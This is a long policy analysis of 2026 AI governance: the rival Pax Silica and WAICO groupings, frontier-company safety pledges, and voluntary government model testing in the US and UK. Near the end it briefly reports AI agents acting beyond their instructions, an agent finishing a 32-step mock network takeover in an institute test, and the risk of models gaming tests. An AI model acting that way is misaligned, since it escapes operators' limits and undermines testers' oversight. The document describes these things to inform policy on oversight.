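The table shows the 24 Pax Silica signatories named in official and press accounts up to June 2026, and the 37 WAICO signatories named up to 31 July 2026. The Pax Silica count matches the total Tanner and colleagues give for the June summit. It includes Finland, Norway and the Philippines, which the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* lists as members. The only full list of WAICO's first 29 signatories is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, from the entertainment site Supercar Blondie, but it fits the regional totals Reuters reported.

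| Region | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| North America | United States | None |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Middle East | Israel, Qatar, UAE | Iran, Oman |
| Central Asia and the Caucasus | Kazakhstan | Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
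| South, East and South-East Asia | India, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | None | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Oceania | Australia | None |

The largest difference is in Africa, where WAICO has thirteen members and Pax Silica has none. Pax Silica has more of the countries that make chips or chip-making equipment, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Pax Silica is a supply-chain pact, so it needs suppliers, while WAICO's promise of wider access to AI appeals to countries that lack it.

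Among the Gulf monarchies, the UAE and Qatar are in Pax Silica, and Oman is a founding member of WAICO. Oman's under-secretary for communications expected membership to bring knowledge-sharing and access to new technology (Ameerudheen, 2026, *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*). Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Kuwait are not among the named members of either group. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that Saudi Arabia had joined neither by mid-November, because each group's latest membership total is one higher than the number of members named.

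### Are these two blocs?

The membership lists are good initial evidence that the two groups are rival blocs. The United States leads one and China the other, and only one of the 60 names appears on both lists. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, China's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "exclusive groupings" and to drawing lines along ideological differences (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The State Department calls Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others" (Lokmat Times, *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI*). That is hard to reconcile with the original declaration, whose signatories wanted networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern".

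But a bloc also needs some discipline over its members, and neither group has shown much. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and neither group appears to have made it choose between them. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan becomes founding member of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds that the country's president attended the opening of the Shanghai conference. Bean notes that a later phase of the American customs project would include Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO that has not joined Pax Silica.

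Pax Silica's members also disagree about what membership is for. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents it as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty", or ability to rely less on foreign technology. According to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*, Helberg has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and wants countries to rely on strong partnerships with the United States instead. The Carnegie Endowment observes that the UAE, though a traditional American ally, has increasingly worked with China on its AI capacity.

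About 110 of the UN's 193 member states are in neither group, even if all 27 EU members count as part of Pax Silica. The two groups look more like rival networks around Washington and Beijing than blocs. They could become blocs if the United States made access to chips depend on staying out of WAICO, or if WAICO adopted technical standards that conflicted with American ones.

### Substance and show

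WAICO may be largely for show. Xi announced in July that the organisation had been established, before any member had ratified its treaty, and in November the Foreign Ministry was still promising to get it running. The ministry's answer is that China ratified first to show its commitment, according to a blog post by Mchunu (2026), *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*. The spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South. Poorer members may still find WAICO worthwhile if it trains officials or gives them access to computing power, even if it never writes a rule. It is too new to have a record of doing either.

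Critics complain that Pax Silica is unfocused, non-binding and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean, who supports the initiative, reports these objections and agrees that it has produced few tangible results. He wanted specific investments and mineral purchase agreements by its first anniversary in December 2026. Neither of Pax Silica's declarations contains a timetable or a budget, so the public has no plan to measure progress against.

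Helberg has called the first declaration "an operational document", according to IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. The State Department claims that the San Francisco text gives members "a path to act". Proposed working groups are weak evidence for that claim, and the customs pilot in Panama is better evidence because it has a defined task and funding. Bean also sees an advantage in the loose structure because it lets Washington make a separate deal with each partner based on what that country can supply.

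### What the texts contain about frontier risk

Neither group's founding purpose includes testing frontier models or reporting dangerous incidents. Pax Silica's first declaration mentions "frontier foundation models" once, in a list of sectors where members might form partnerships. Its reference to "trustworthy systems" appears in text about reliable suppliers and who controls the networks, but a model from a trusted supplier could still help someone make a biological weapon.

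The San Francisco Declaration comes a little closer to addressing AI safety. Its definition of sensitive technologies includes software and knowledge, and the declaration covers misuse as well as theft, so it could apply to a stolen frontier model. This matters because a thief could remove the developer's safeguards. The declaration does not address a developer losing control of its own model. The proposed working group on security and resilience could do so, but the State Department has published only the group's title.

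Several members of Pax Silica work on frontier risks outside the group. The United Kingdom, for instance, tests models through its own institute and signed the Bletchley Declaration. Pax Silica's omission of these risks therefore reflects its limited remit and does not necessarily mean that its members are unconcerned.

The only reference to safety in Xinhua's summary of the WAICO agreement is the word "safe", listed between "beneficial" and "fair". China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya went further in 2023, when they signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm.

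## How companies take part and what they have signed

Pax Silica and WAICO are groups of governments, so the companies that build frontier models join international discussions in other ways. Host governments invite them, UN bodies give them seats on commissions or hear them as witnesses, and the companies sign pledges. These pledges contain the most detailed promises about frontier risk. The main pledges are the Seoul commitments of 2024, a separate set of commitments by Chinese companies, the European Union's code of practice and the White House Accord of September 2026.

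### How a company gets a seat

The simplest way for a company to take part is to be invited by the host government. Britain included ten companies in its closed session on testing at Bletchley, and France seated AI executives with the G7 leaders at a working lunch in Évian in June 2026. An invited company can speak to heads of government without promising anything in return, but the next host may not invite it.

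The White House also chooses which companies to invite to its meetings. On 4 August 2026 it called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI developers were unhappy about the secrecy. They have a practical reason to complain, because they have to guess at rules that their larger competitors already know.

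Company executives sit on the commission that the International Telecommunication Union convened in July 2026. Executives have also briefed the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke to it about the risks of AI on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. Witnesses can influence the views of the Council's members but cannot vote.

Companies that sign a loosely worded pledge can also gain a say in what it means in practice. Signatories of the EU code have formed a taskforce, chaired by the European Commission's AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. In Washington, officials met the White House Accord's signatories on 3 December 2026 to discuss how to carry it out.

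### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the start of the Seoul summit. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, names 16 companies and institutes:

- nine from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
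- two from South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- two from the UAE: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII)
- one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu AI)

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. Those three went further than their government, which did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

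Each of the original signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In it, the company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. It must explain how it chose those thresholds, give specific examples and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. It must also describe its safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights, and the procedure it will follow when a model reaches a threshold.

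The signatories' strictest promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. A company that kept this promise would have to abandon a model after spending heavily on it, perhaps while a competitor released a similar one.

The companies keep much discretion, however. They set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", so a company could choose thresholds that its models are unlikely to reach. They must explain how outsiders help to assess their models, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none do. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer some way behind the leaders could argue that it has no frontier models and nothing to report.

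Companies may keep details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share those details with trusted parties, such as their home government, which the text defines as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. OpenAI would therefore share them with the US government, Zhipu with the Chinese government and G42 with the UAE government. Companies from rival countries made the same promise, but nothing in it would give a government information about another country's models.

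### How far companies kept the Seoul promises

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The best count comes from METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories and links to any framework they have published.

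Six companies had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had done less than they promised. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but did not include a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Nine of the 11 American signatories had a framework, as the pledge required, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese companies had one, but one of the two Emirati companies did.

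Progress also slowed after the deadline. An earlier version of METR's index, from March 2025, lists 11 published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Over the next nine months the total rose by one, when Nvidia published its framework. The six companies that had published nothing by December had missed the deadline by ten months, and the Seoul text provides no penalty for that.

METR checks whether a suitable document exists. It does not score the documents, and it warns that listing a framework does not mean endorsing its contents. The count therefore shows only whether companies kept their promise to publish, not whether they kept the harder promises. Someone would need access to a company's internal test results to find out whether it had monitored its thresholds honestly or ever held back a model because of them.

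Critics of several frameworks published in February 2025 pointed to disclaimers that would let a company relax its safeguards if its competitors were taking greater risks. The Seoul text contains no such exception. It does allow a company to change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and a company could try to use that provision to justify a weaker framework.

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four major developers had agreed to let the British government's institute test their models before release. Politico found the following April that three of the four had not yet given that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

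### The Chinese industry's commitments

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China published AI Safety Commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. They promised to test their models for safety, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and cannot do.

DeepSeek and Alibaba signed this pledge but none of the other three, so a comparison that covered only the Seoul commitments would wrongly suggest that they had promised nothing. Zhipu signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, which makes it the clearest link between the two.

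### Who signed the EU code

The European Union's code of practice is more closely tied to law than the other pledges. Independent experts wrote it with input from many interested groups, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign, but the AI Act applies to them either way. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act's duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security.

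Companies have a commercial reason to sign the EU code of practice, because the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

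In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They include the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

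Meta declined to sign the code. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, G42, TII and Nvidia are also missing from the list of signatories. Their absence is weaker evidence of opposition than Meta's refusal, since some may not think they need the code for what they sell in Europe.

The list has become shorter since the code opened for signature. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign, but in September 2026 the list had only 22, even counting xAI. Delays in listing new signatures, which the Commission warns about, would not explain a fall. All the large American developers that Kroet and Bertuzzi named in 2025 were still on the list, so the companies that left were probably smaller.

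### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest and shortest of the four pledges, at about 300 words on a single page. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

Zuckerberg was the pledge's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) says he began thinking about it the week before, at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping of China. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to the other executives before their lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support for it, and two people told Politico that administration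 officials helped shape the text. All of this rests on unnamed sources, but two news organisations reached the same account. Meta declined to comment.

The Accord sets out what it calls four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative American site, reproduces the wording. Each company should:

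- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended
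- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls and receiving the reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law later. It recommends the steps to every company that trains or deploys frontier models, but only the signatories declare a commitment to them.

The Accord is a signed text with no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution in remarks to reporters. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) described a change of direction from June, when Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to scrutinise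 models before release.

The Accord is more specific about oversight than the Seoul commitments but weaker on consequences. It calls for an external auditor and a board committee, whereas the Seoul commitments leave outside assessment largely to the company. But the Accord sets no thresholds, and it contains no promise to withhold a dangerous model or to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. An auditor who checks that controls are "operating as intended" is checking them against the company's own intentions, so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed.

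The signed text had no timetable either. The White House supplied one after the meeting on 3 December. According to its statement, as relayed by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. These dates make it possible to tell whether a company is late, but they come from the government's account of a meeting, and no deadline had passed by early December.

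Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists the heads of the chip designer AMD and the software company Palantir among the guests who did not sign. The companies' reasons are not known. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so they probably do not object to pledges in general.

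### Companies and pledges compared

The table combines the official lists with METR's count. "Framework" means a safety framework of the kind that the Seoul signatories promised to publish.

| Company or institute | Seoul commitments (list of February 2025) | Framework (METR, December 2025) | Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) | EU code (list of September 2026) | White House Accord (September 2026) |
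|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Signed | Published | No | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic (US) | Signed | Published | No | Signed | Signed |
| Google (US) | Signed | Published | No | Signed | Signed |
| Meta (US) | Signed | Published | No | Declined | Signed |
| xAI (US) | Signed | Published | No | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Nvidia (US) | Signed | Published | No | Not listed | Signed |
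| Microsoft (US) | Signed | Published | No | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon (US) | Signed | Published | No | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Mistral (France) | Signed | None | No | Signed | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | Not promised | Signed | Not listed | No |
| Alibaba (China) | No | Not promised | Signed | Not listed | No |
| Zhipu (China) | Signed | None | Signed | Not listed | No |
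| G42 (UAE) | Signed | Published | No | Not listed | No |
| TII (UAE) | Signed | None | No | Not listed | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only companies in the table to have signed all three pledges open to them. No pledge includes every company. The Seoul commitments come closest, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most prominent developers, have not signed them. Meta seems to object to some kinds of pledge more than others, since it refused the one backed by a regulator but drafted the one that was not.

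### Calls to slow down together

None of these pledges limits how fast companies develop new models. In September 2026, some of the industry's leaders began to argue for such limits. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps, according to the Indian news agency ANI: outside evaluators embedded in companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

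The case for coordination is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, and the world gains little safety if those rivals soon build the same model. A company may therefore be willing to slow down only if the others do too. The same reasoning supports international cooperation, since American companies could fear falling behind Chinese ones.

A company can adopt embedded evaluators without anyone else's agreement. These are outside specialists who work within the company, where they could in principle watch a model develop instead of receiving it shortly before release. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk endorsed the idea in a post that read "Dario is right", but the post did not commit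 his company to anything.

Other executives disagreed. Huang rejected calls to pause AI, and Zuckerberg wanted each laboratory to set its own pace, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese report drawing on Politico and Business Insider. On 14 September, Trump dismissed the worries as the latest hoax. Vice President JD Vance suspected that proposals for more regulation might be a "Trojan horse" for companies that would profit from new rules.

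The Accord, signed 17 days after Amodei's essay, took up outside evaluation but not the pace of AI development. That omission probably made it easier for both Amodei and Zuckerberg to sign. Including outside evaluators was still a real change for the administration. Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many of the groups best able to do the work. Those groups had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation and whose supporters often favour slower AI development.

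The Accord's third step added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had already promised independent evaluation, but it added more for signatories that had not. An "external auditor or evaluator" does not have to be embedded, so a company could meet the Accord's terms with occasional visits and still fall well short of what Amodei proposed.

### Should companies write their own rules?

The Accord is an unusually clear case of a company writing the rules for its own industry, since Zuckerberg drafted the text that Meta then signed. 24h also relays Politico's report that in an August call with Trump he had spoken against a proposed independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the non-profit that supervises American stockbrokers. A company with this much influence can offer a mild pledge in place of a stricter rule. Eastland describes the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules.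 In a Quinnipiac poll from the same period, more than seven in ten American voters said they preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails.

Vance's suspicion points to a different danger, that large companies might welcome strict rules because smaller competitors could not afford to follow them. One complaint is that the rules will be too weak and the other that they will be too burdensome, but in both cases the companies that help write the rules shape them to suit themselves. The smaller developers that objected to Washington's private rulebook were worried about this kind of influence.

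Companies can reply that nobody else knows enough to write workable rules. They see a model's behaviour during training, months before any outsider, and they know which safeguards are practical. The UN panel's finding that most countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model supports them. Zuckerberg has also defended the Accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. That claim has at least some support, since six competitors signed the text within a week of its conception despite their public quarrel over pace.

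Governments need the companies' knowledge, but that is not a reason to let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision depends on how to weigh a model's benefits against the danger to people who never agreed to bear it. The EU code separates the two roles better than the Accord does, since independent experts drafted it and companies contributed what they knew. Embedded evaluators could also narrow the knowledge gap between governments and companies, provided that they may report their findings to someone outside the company they are evaluating.

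## Voluntary model testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

The American and British governments both examine frontier models before public release, but only if the developer agrees. The United States has two arrangements. One is a largely secret scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026, led by security agencies and the Treasury. The other is a set of older agreements between developers and a small centre in the Commerce Department. Britain relies on its AI Security Institute (AISI). None of these arrangements gives either government the power to stop a release.

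### The American scheme, step by step

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the scheme. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department already had testing agreements with developers, but the order gave it only a consulting role.

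The developer starts the process by asking whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, based on classified tests of the model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the scheme.

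The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days. News reports, such as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), usually describe this as a review before public release. The order says "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which can be much earlier because companies now release some powerful models in stages. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos to roughly 50 organisations and expanded this to about 200 in June. Under the order's wording, officials would see such a model before the first 50 organisations did. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the order's terms.

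Next, the government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, so that operators of important systems can repair their software first. Mondaq notes that the order has no criteria for choosing these partners, although early access to a leading model could be worth a lot to a business.

Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The company may release the model whatever the assessments show, because Trump expressly refused to authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An agency that wanted to block a model would need some other legal power, such as export controls.

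### A framework the public cannot read

The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it three days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. The Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both accounts could be right if the three companies saw a draft but not the final version. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

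The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model, and called the process "productive". *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency wants access to "all" models, but that its deputy director did not name the participants. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close the agency is to that goal.

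The secrecy soon led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another American advocacy group, asked the White House in a letter to release the framework.

The US government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. That reason doesn't apply to the names of the participating companies, or to the rules on confidentiality and the choice of partners.

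### The Commerce Department's centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's new vocabulary.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to submit new models to the centre before release. By June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Semafor reported that the new framework would probably mirror existing evaluations, so these companies may have noticed little change in the testing.

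The centre's work extends beyond hacking to chemistry. In October 2026 its partner Scale AI, an American company, published DualChem, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models. It should help government agencies judge the risks of using a model for chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

But the US centre is struggling. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safe particular systems are, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

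Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff recently had to start reporting informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Outsiders will find it hard to know which of these happens while the centre publishes nothing.

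### American measures since October 2026

Trump does not appear to have issued another order on model testing between October and early December 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October. Carter lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring, which puts the deadline at about the start of February 2027. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that appointments like Clayton's frame model safety as a matter of national security and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows AI's risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights.

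On 16 October the Commerce Department's standards institute, the NSA and CISA issued advice to organisations on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents (NSA, 2026). The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaches the limits its operator set. They exclude cases where a hacker tricks an agent with planted instructions, because they count the resulting actions as instructed.

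In its summary, the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points, give each agent only the access its task requires, keep a quick means of shutting it down and assess the risks before starting. This advice fills a gap in the June scheme, because a review timed to a model's release can come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

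In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director gave a rare public account of cooperation with AI developers. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, American AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The companies' warning counts in favour of voluntary cooperation, but the agencies did not identify the affected cryptography, so independent experts cannot check their conclusion.

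California, New York and Illinois have binding laws on frontier AI. A company that declines federal testing must still obey them where they apply.

### How Britain's institute gets access

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. It is part of the government's technology department and has no regulatory powers.

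The institute negotiates access with each developer. The government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that express an intention to work together on security but create no legal duty to hand over a model. The institute and the developer settle privately when testing starts, how long it lasts and which version the testers receive. The version matters because a model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out. Some developers supply a version with fewer safeguards so that testers can measure the underlying ability.

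Testers assess what a model can do in hacking, chemistry and biology, whether it can act without supervision, and how easily a user can defeat its safeguards. The developer receives the findings and can fix problems before release. The institute publishes some results but doesn't certify any model as safe, and the developer decides whether to release the model. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, so developers had become much more willing to give access than they were in spring 2024.

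### The 32-step network attack

In the institute's best-known test of 2026, an AI agent attacks a cyber range, a mock computer network that in this case imitates a company's. To succeed, the agent has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Earlier tests mostly consisted of short, separate puzzles, which don't show whether a model can carry out a long plan in which one mistake may block every later step.

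In the institute's first published results, from March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged nearly ten with the same amount of computing, and more when the testers increased that amount. In April the institute reported that Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. Mythos averaged 22 steps.

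This is strong evidence that models had become much better at long attacks in under two years, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a real company. The mock network had no human defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms that would have alerted a real security team. The institute acknowledged these limits and did not claim that Mythos could break into a well-defended network.

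Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos when the institute published its result, so the government test did not hold back the model. The published result was still useful to others, such as company security staff deciding how quickly to repair their systems. The American scheme offers them nothing comparable, because its tests are classified and its participants do not have to disclose anything.

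### Why both governments rely on consent

The incoming Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By September 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay partly to a wish to align with the Trump administration. Ministers also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and the institute was getting access to models without a law.

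The American government has given its reasons more openly, and one of them is competition. The first draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days with a model, and Trump called off the signing in May because he worried that the order would weaken American companies' lead over China. The White House cut the period to 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the reviews mandatory. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents cybersecurity and American leadership in AI as goals of the same policy.

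Another reason for voluntary testing is speed. Officials completed the framework in two months, whereas binding rules would have to come from Congress. The NSA also knows things about attacks on American systems that cannot go in a public statute. A voluntary scheme lets it use that knowledge and revise its threshold without new legislation.

The obvious weakness of voluntary testing is that a firm can refuse. The developers with the most worrying models have the most to lose from a test, and the American scheme would not require anyone to disclose that they had refused. The largest American developers seem to be cooperating, which gets them expert testing and goodwill from a large customer. But they have had to give up little so far. Cooperation will be harder when a test threatens to delay a valuable product that a competitor is also about to launch.

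On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for binding national rules, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the Commerce Department's centre. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI was motivated by both genuine concern and self-interest, since compulsory tests would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should base its acceptance of AI on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

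Some critics have the opposite worry, that companies may not feel free to decline. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the government's role in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict when Trump signed the order. It was suing to overturn the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. A company in that position may agree to testing for fear of worse treatment. It could not base a legal claim of mistreatment on the order, which creates no enforceable rights against the government.

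A statute could reduce both problems by requiring every developer above a public threshold to submit its models and giving those developers a right to appeal unfair treatment. Classified tests could remain classified. Such a law would take longer to pass and amend, and a badly chosen threshold could stay in force for years. These drawbacks are reasons to draft the law carefully more than reasons to keep testing voluntary.

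### Between Washington and Brussels

The United Kingdom's approach to model testing is closer to that of the United States than to the EU's. Both governments rely on developers' consent, both removed "safety" from their institute's name in 2025, and both focus on security threats. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers that neither government has claimed.

Britain is closer to the European Union on what the public should know. Its institute publishes methods and results, and the government supported the International AI Safety Report, which fits the European Commission's call for a credible scientific baseline. In its 2024 promise, Labour also accepted the European principle that the most powerful models need binding rules, but ministers have not yet introduced a bill, so that agreement remains mostly theoretical.

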